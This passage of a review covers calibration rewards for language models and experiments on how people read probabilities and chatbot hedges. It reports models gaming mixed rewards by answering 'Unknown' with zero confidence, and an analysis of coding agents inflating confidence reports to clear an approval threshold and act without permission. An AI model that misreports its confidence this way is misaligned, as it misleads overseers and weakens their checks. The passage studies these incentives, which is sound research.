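| Log | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.043 | 74% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.19 | 0.057 | 75% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.18 | 0.054 | 74% | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 74% | 790 |
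| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.095 | 74% | 2,692 |

(Turtel and colleagues don't report skill scores. The skill column is a separate calculation from their Brier scores. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would score 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204. Using the training set's base rate of 27.0% instead makes almost no difference.)

Training roughly doubled the model's skill. With the Brier reward, the 95% interval for the improvement in the Brier score runs from 0.012 to 0.031, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test questions. But the model became only slightly better at telling which events would happen. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to break down the improvement and attributed more than half of it to a reduction in bias (probabilities being too high or too low on average). Adjusting the original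 model's probabilities might have achieved some of this without any training, but the study didn't test this. Taking the median of five forecasts from the original model achieved about a third of the improvement that training did, lowering the Brier score to 0.179.

The ranking of the rewards is much less certain than the benefit of training. The comparison in the table used one training run per reward, and two runs with the same reward can differ by chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training runs three times each, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165 against 0.166). The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.164 to 0.168, so a gap of 0.001 is weak evidence that the log reward is better. The log reward also had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run had a higher ECE than the best Brier run.

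The copies also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they used different amounts of computation. The copy trained with the beta reward centered on 50% wrote the longest answers, on average seven times as long as those from the copy with the shortest, and had the worst Brier score of the five. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

### Rewarding correct answers as well as honest confidence

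A model that answers a factual question supplies both the answer and its confidence in that answer, so a Brier reward alone would give it a perfect score for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model that forecasts news events can't exploit the reward this way because it doesn't choose the event.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for being correct. If the model states confidence q, their reward, called RLCR, is

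1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Averaged over many questions, the reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. It therefore ranks models in the same order as Kalai and colleagues' threshold scoring averaged over all thresholds.

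The balance between the two parts affects whether a model can score higher by giving up. The table shows the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer with honest confidence. Where that reward is negative, the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero in every column.

| Chance that the best answer is correct | Brier reward alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus twice the Brier | Correctness plus log |
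|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier reward doubled, giving up yields a higher expected reward whenever the best answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. With the log reward, the threshold is about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit these weaknesses. Here is the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on questions about a set of documents, from which the researchers had removed two documents at random:

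| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which fits the theory well. Some of the models ended up replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer that to a confident guess, but these models also gave that reply to questions they could have answered. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On one set of mathematics problems the same two mixed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, while on another they reduced it only slightly.

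Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe. Apart from constants, each is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' tests at different thresholds. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, a correct answer given with confidence c earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to c, and a wrong one loses the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) over the same range. The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give the reward used in RLCR.

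The proof covers only the best strategy, which training may not find. When trained with one reward that passed the test, a mixture of Brier and log terms, the small model reached 33% accuracy on easier mathematics problems, compared with 53% when the reward depended only on correctness.

RLCR did well in Damani and colleagues' experiments, which compare two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with the Brier term and one without. Weather archives can't supply an experiment like this. On document questions like those in the last table, accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with the Brier term and 63.0% without), but ECE was 0.03 with it and 0.37 without it. The copy trained on correctness alone apparently reported 100% confidence in every answer, since a model that does so and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of 0.37.

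The RLCR model also had instructions to discuss its uncertainty before giving a number. Adding those instructions to the other copy reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while removing them from the RLCR model raised its ECE only to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

Calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six other sets, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other copy and 0.40 for the model before training. That is an improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The St. Louis forecasters had a similar problem when they moved from forecasting rain at a point to forecasting rain over an area.

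A developer could instead train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. On the document questions, this worked nearly as well as RLCR, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.21. On mathematics, it worked better than RLCR, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17. RLCR's clearest advantage was on the six unfamiliar sets, where its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.24 and 0.33 for the second models.

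### Confidence within longer texts

Long answers need a confidence figure for each part. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained language models to write a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A grader gives each sentence a factuality score f between 0 and 1, and the reward for confidence c depends on

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

which is highest when c equals f. The program averages this over the sentences and adds smaller rewards for things like informativeness and correct formatting.

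Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of texts with the same sentences. One text in each pair carried the grader's scores, the other carried random wrong ones, and the model learned to prefer the first. The table gives results for 183 biographies, a subject that wasn't the focus of the training data. All the methods rated the same fixed text.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation with factuality |
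|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the original model | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Comparing several sampled answers | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Training with the log reward | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| Training with pairs | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

(These Brier scores compare confidence with a graded factuality score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so they aren't comparable with the others in this section.)

The trained models ranked sentences hardly better than the sampling method did. Their main advantage was a more accurate scale, which relabeling the sampling method's scores might also have provided. They were also about 20 times faster, because they wrote each answer only once. The results were similar when the models wrote their own text, and their answers were as long and as accurate as before.

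Zhang and colleagues found that the log reward worked better than a squared-error reward, and they attribute this partly to the log score being proper. But squared error is also proper, so the log score's heavier penalty for confident mistakes is a more likely reason.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, are more pessimistic about rewarding calibration in long text. Their objection is that the program compares whole answers that contain different claims. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same chemist:

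| Biography | Claims that are true | Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy claims | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Mostly difficult claims | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

The first biography, the easy one, is overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated, but the first has the better score. The program therefore makes the first more likely, along with its exaggerated confidence. The first would also have the better log score if its confidence were 99% instead of 100%.

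Liu and Wang first tried rewarding true claims and calibration together, but about 95% of the model's confidence figures ended up above 90%. They then trained for the two aims in separate stages. In one stage, a larger language model corrected only the confidence figures in an answer to match a fact-check, and the model being trained learned to prefer the corrected version. In the next, each true claim earned 0.4 points and each false one lost 0.6, so including a claim raised the expected score only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. They applied this reward only to the words of the claims, to avoid disturbing the confidence figures.

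These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on FactBench, a set of requests for long factual answers. The last column is a separate calculation of what a constant forecast of each model's accuracy would score:

| Training | True claims | ECE | Chance of ranking a true claim above a false one | Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 61% | 0.200 | 0.171 |
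| Brier reward for confidence only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 60% | 0.197 | 0.169 |
| Joint reward for truth and confidence | 83.9% | 0.143 | 62% | 0.188 | 0.135 |
| Corrected pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 65% | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Corrected pairs, then reward for true claims | 84.4% | 0.136 | 67% | 0.195 | 0.132 |

The separated training produced the most true claims and the best ranking. On biographies, 66% of the resulting model's claims were true, compared with 46% for the original model. Liu and Wang judge calibration mainly by ranking, which ECE does not measure. But the Brier score also depends on ranking, and on that score training on the corrected pairs did worse than training with the Brier reward they replaced.

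None of these models beat a constant forecast. Part of the reason may be the corrected confidence figures, which the larger model raised above 80% for claims that the fact-check supported and lowered to near zero for the rest. These figures use hindsight, and no proper score ensures that a model trained to prefer them will be right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. A program could still use the figures to decide which claims to delete, but readers shouldn't take them as probabilities.

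The two studies don't settle whether directly rewarding calibration works in long text. Zhang and colleagues' log reward did about as well as their paired texts, while Liu and Wang's Brier reward barely changed the ranking. The studies used different rewards, models and graders, and one rated sentences while the other rated claims. A useful test would keep the text fixed during training and vary only the confidence figures, which would remove the variation in claims that Liu and Wang blame for their result.

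### When high confidence earns something else

Even a well-designed reward for calibration may fail if stating high confidence brings other benefits. Suppose a coding agent must ask before changing a program unless it reports at least 90% confidence, and its training also rewards it for working without interruption. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that if some tasks are beyond such an agent's reliable ability, it can't always choose the best action and report its confidence honestly while also acting without permission.

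The simplest case has an approval rate that rises in step with the reported confidence r. If the true chance of success is p, and a successful approval is worth one unit of task reward, the agent maximizes

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A r

where w_C is the weight on calibration and w_A the weight on autonomy. The best report is p + w_A/(2w_C), up to the limit of 100%. If autonomy has a fifth of the weight of calibration, the agent adds 10 percentage points to every report.

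A fixed threshold produces a different pattern. Suppose approval requires a reported 90% chance of success and is worth 0.04 on a scale where the calibration penalty is (r − p)². An agent then gains by exaggerating to 90% whenever its true chance is between 70% and 90%. At 75%, for example, the penalty is 0.0225. At 60%, the penalty would be 0.09, so the agent does better to report honestly. If the tasks between 70% and 90% are spread evenly, the agent will succeed on only about 80% of those for which it reports exactly 90%. An overseer could detect this 10-point gap from about a hundred graded tasks, but detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many.

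The overseer could respond by treating "90%" as 80%. That would work in the first case, where the agent inflates its reports steadily and subtracting 10 points recovers most of the original ones. It works less well with a threshold, because the agent gives the same number for a task with a 71% chance of success as for one with an 89% chance, and nobody can tell them apart from the report.

The mathematics is sound, but the incentive to inflate confidence exists only if the agent's training reward includes a benefit that depends on the confidence report. If a developer trains a model with RLCR and adds an approval threshold later, without further training, the training reward does not favor inflated reports. Lovén and colleagues tested their prediction in 540 configurations by sampling several outputs and selecting the one with the highest combined payoff. The selected reports were inflated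 as expected, which supports the claim that selection follows the incentive, although the researchers had built that incentive into the payoff.

However, a developer could accidentally create one by combining a proper score with marks from a language-model judge, because the judges that Xu and colleagues tested favored exaggerated reviews.

The theory also treats each task separately. In practice, an overseer who checks results could withdraw an agent's autonomy after too many failures, which would discourage exaggeration. The size of this effect depends on how often the overseer checks and whether training takes later losses into account.

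Lovén and colleagues suggest separating roles as one solution. For example, a developer could have a second model estimate the agent's chance of success and train that model only on a proper score, so that it is not rewarded for approval. Damani and colleagues' results suggest this may have a drawback. Their second models were about as good as RLCR on familiar questions but less well calibrated on unfamiliar ones, where an overseer would need them most.

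## Experiments on how people read stated uncertainty

A calibrated probability helps readers only if they understand it roughly as the forecaster meant it. Psychologists have long studied how people interpret rain probabilities. Readers can misunderstand either the number or the event it describes.

### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) tested for both mistakes in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, using a questionnaire that 79 people, mostly students, answered in Eugene, Oregon, in May 1979. Most respondents understood the numbers. When asked what an 80% forecast meant, 90% chose the right answer from four options. For a 20% forecast, 65% chose the right answer, and most of the others chose rain on "exactly" 2 of 10 similar occasions, which is only slightly wrong.

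The event caused much more trouble, whether the forecast used a number or a word:

| What people thought the forecast described | "30%" forecast | "Precipitation is likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at any one point in the area (correct) | 39% | 28% |
| Rain somewhere in the area | 56% | 44% |
| How long it would rain | 3% | 14% |
| How much of the area would get rain | 3% | 14% |

Some meteorologists wanted to drop probabilities from public forecasts because people misunderstood them. The last column is good evidence against doing so, because people misread the worded forecast at least as often. The gap between 39% and 28% is not statistically significant, and the sample was small and unrepresentative. The most common mistake is understandable, because the professional forecasters in St. Louis also had trouble distinguishing rain at a point from rain somewhere in the area.

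For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002 whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. About two thirds of the 103 New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists mean, and about a quarter chose time. In Amsterdam (117 people), Berlin (219), Milan (203) and Athens (108), only a fifth to a third chose days, and time was the most popular answer. People who choose time or region think that it will definitely rain and that only the duration or the place is in doubt. A few people gave other interpretations, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

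Even two thirds may overstate how many New Yorkers understood the forecast. None of the three options distinguished rain at a given point from rain somewhere in the area, so someone who chose "days" could still have made the mistake that was most common in Eugene.

Experience with probability forecasts helped only a little. New York's mass media had carried rain probabilities since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s, while Milan had them only on the internet and Athens hardly at all. Apart from those in New York, respondents in cities with longer exposure did no better. Among individuals, the correlation between choosing "days" and the share of their lives spent with such forecasts was only 0.2. Weather services contributed to the confusion. On its website, the Dutch service explained 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places", which mixes up the chance of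 rain with the area it covers.

Misreading the chance of rain made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. The lowest chance at which they would take one averaged 56% among people who thought the percentage referred to days, 54% among those who thought it referred to time, and 51% among those who thought it referred to region. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people can use a number sensibly without being able to define it.

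Clearer wording also seems to help. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), psychologist Susan Joslyn says that Americans also confuse the chance of rain with how much of the area or day will be rainy. Her team found that stating the chance of no rain alongside the chance of rain significantly reduced these errors. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to explain what the percentage refers to.

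### Decisions with and without probabilities

Several experiments have tested people's decisions, often by paying them according to how well they chose. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, knowing the cost of salting and the loss if an unsalted road froze. One group got a single temperature forecast and the size of a typical error. Another group also learned how uncertain each night's forecast was, and earned more, with less variation in earnings. Telling a further group the probability of freezing brought no extra benefit, although the cost-loss rule requires that probability. Few participants came close to the best possible result, so people given a probability may still need help turning it into a decision.

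In a later experiment, Roulston and Kaplan asked students to choose between outcomes that depended on the temperature. Those who saw a range around the forecast picked the more probable outcome 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who saw only a single value. The improvement was about the same for students of business, science and the humanities.

Joslyn and LeClerc used the road-salting task in 2012 to study trust as well. Participants who received uncertainty estimates made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people with single-value forecasts grew reluctant to act on them, but uncertainty estimates reduced this reluctance. In 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often a computer's advice to salt turned out to be a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice,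 but adding a probability made them follow it more often and make better decisions. A plausible reason is that people don't see a forecast of a 30% chance of frost as a mistake when the night stays warm.

Most of these participants were students. Stephens and colleagues reached a wider group with the Weather Game, an online game in which more than 8,000 players chose when and where to sell ice cream. Players who saw only a weather symbol overestimated the chance of rain. Those who saw a numerical probability answered better than those who saw the same information as a picture or as "high", "medium" or "low". But people who volunteer for a game about forecasts may be unusually interested in them.

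The broadest evidence comes from *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022), which identified 327 relevant studies. It concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. Mylne's review reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on this one, so it adds little independent support. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025), a newer review of reviews on risk communication in all fields, finds that most reviews concern health and that North American and European studies dominate. The conclusion is therefore well supported for those regions and less certain elsewhere.

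### Words with fixed meanings

Weather services also attach probability ranges to words. In US forecasts, "slight chance" usually means 20%, "chance" means 30 to 50%, and "likely" means 60 or 70%. A verifier who knows these definitions can score the words almost as easily as numbers, but most readers have never seen the definitions.

Readers also interpret the same phrase differently depending on the event. Mylne reports that someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%, although the official figure is 20%. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, note that words remain imprecise even when they are given numerical ranges. Ripberger and colleagues recommend printing the number beside the word, as in "possible (20% chance)". This suits both readers who are comfortable with numbers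 and those who rely more on the description.

A number can also mislead if the forecaster has changed it to please the audience. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that when The Weather Channel had forecast a 20% chance of rain, it had rained only about 5% of the time, and that the company deliberately exaggerated small chances of rain. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than an unexpectedly dry day. In the Eugene questionnaire, respondents were told that it was raining by noon, and they rated the morning's forecast more highly the higher its probability had been. An audience that judges forecasts mainly on wet days will therefore prefer a forecaster who overstates the chance of rain.

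Because of this bias, someone who should take precautions when the chance of rain exceeds 10% would be misled by a forecast of 20% when the real chance is 5%. But the two media sources whose rain forecasts Brooks and colleagues checked in Oklahoma City erred the other way, predicting too little rain.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's answer

Chatbot developers may face the opposite pressure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that training on human preferences could make models too convincing, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They didn't test this, but they measured how convincing the models' explanations were.

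The study's 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Some participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. Others saw versions of three different lengths that began with phrases like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on this test.

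That can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

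Readers trusted long explanations from GPT-3.5 (a median of 115 words) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than bare replies that gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. But they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare replies.

Readers thought an answer much more likely to be correct when the phrase expressed more confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that hedges matching the model's confidence would help, but the researchers sorted existing responses and did not test a chatbot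 that hedges this way.

Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no other way to find the right one. An orchard owner can respond to a forecast of likely frost by lighting the heaters, but a chatbot user who doubts an answer often needs another source of information.

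### Hedges that make people check

In an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI system, four right and four wrong. Some of them saw half the AI's answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", and others saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

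| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct overall | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges raised it by less, and that gain was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so this is only weak evidence that saying "I" matters.

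Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. Its benefit must have come from making people more careful. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet when an answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. Their accuracy was nearly as high on answers without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%), which suggests that a few hedges made them warier of the system in general.

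General wariness is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but less so when it is usually right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, those who saw the unhedged AI would do better than those without AI once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 58%. Today's models would exceed both thresholds on many kinds of question, so the strong result of the group without AI shouldn't be taken as typical.

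First-person hedges may also make people less willing to use a system. On a five-point scale, willingness was 3.25 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they improved accuracy most.

### General warnings and detailed confidence

Most chatbots show a warning that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people that compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing the risks of using language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained why the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw them would have about a 62% chance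 of trusting the models less than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Cards about health lowered trust further.

But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence rose among those who knew more about AI, as measured by two test questions, and fell among those who like analytical thinking less. A warning that applies equally to every answer has no resolution, so people can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. The study measured attitudes after scripted conversations, so it doesn't show whether people relied on better answers afterwards.

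In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on each word based on how low a probability the model had assigned it.

| Display | Main effect compared with no uncertainty |
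|---|---|
| One score | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of other sources |
| Shading for each word | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. More detail did not make people more cautious, and people seem to have relied on the scores for each step instead of checking. The shading may have misled people about what was uncertain, because word probabilities also depend on phrasing. The displays each differed in design and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences.

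### Faithful hedges and understood hedges

A chatbot's "probably" can mislead readers because it doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty or because they take it to mean something else. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) tests the first problem. It compares how decisive each claim sounds with how consistently the model makes it when asked the same question repeatedly. If a model flatly states that a roof dates from 1965 but gives other dates in half of its repeated answers, its wording is unfaithful. The models tested often sounded certain when their repeated answers disagreed.

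The test requires someone to put a number on the wording, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses human raters for this. A language model wrote sentences that gave the same answer with different degrees of confidence, people rated the confidence each one expressed, and the researchers used the dataset to compare how models express confidence.

How people rate a phrase may still differ from how they act on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after each of many phrases:

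| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The results are clear at the extremes of the scale but less so in the middle. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. The percentages also measure how many people relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be right. If everyone thought an answer was 70% likely to be right and needed only 60% to rely on it, the percentage would be 100.

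These errors can add up. Suppose a model gives 1965 as the date of a roof in 60% of its repeated answers, though such answers are right only 50% of the time. It writes "I'm fairly sure", which annotators take to mean 75% and a homeowner reads as 90%. The model's confidence is 10 points too high, its wording adds 15, and the homeowner's reading adds another 15, so the homeowner ends up 40 points too confident. A test of faithfulness would detect only the gap between 60% and 75%. Better training might close that gap, but the homeowner's misreading calls for clearer words or a number.

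### What chatbots can borrow from weather forecasts

Developers could easily copy the weather services' best practice and write "probably (70%)", with a fixed range for each word, but readers would still need to know what the 70% refers to. After a paragraph of ten claims, "70% confident" could mean that the main claim is 70% likely to be true, that the whole paragraph is, or that about seven of the ten claims are true. Rain forecasts cause similar confusion between rain at a point, rain somewhere in the area and rain over part of it. Following Gigerenzer and colleagues, a chatbot could add, "Of the dates I give with this confidence, about 7 in 10 are right." That would be honest only if someone had checked the figure on similar questions.

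Attaching a number to every claim would remove some of this ambiguity, but it would fill a long answer with numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues' results are a reason to test such displays before assuming they help. Marking only the claims that matter to the reader's decision might work better, but the chatbot would have to know what that decision was.

The public's familiarity with weather forecasts is harder to reproduce for chatbots. People who hear a rain forecast in the morning know by evening whether it rained, and over the years they can get a rough sense of how far to trust the forecasts. Someone who asks a chatbot about roof tiles may never learn whether the answer was right, and next week's question may be about tax. The survey in five cities suggests that familiarity doesn't teach people the definition of a probability, but the umbrella answers suggest they may not need it for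 simple decisions. Chatbot users also lack the definition, and they often can't learn from outcomes instead.

The experiments also differ from everyday use. Researchers chose the questions, often made the AI wrong half the time, and usually observed people for a single session. Kim and colleagues discarded 252 of their 656 responses under rules meant to exclude bots and careless participants, so their results describe fairly attentive readers. People asking about their own symptoms may check more carefully or accept a reassuring answer more readily. They may also stop noticing hedges after seeing hundreds of them, which an eight-question test can't detect.

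Records of real conversations fill some of these gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records show what users write next, but mostly not what users believe or later decide. If a user reads "I'm not sure, but the tiles probably contain no asbestos" and ends the chat, the record can't show whether they sent a sample to a laboratory or drilled into the tiles. To find out, researchers would have to vary the hedges in a working chatbot and follow up with users for weeks, including users who received wrong answers.
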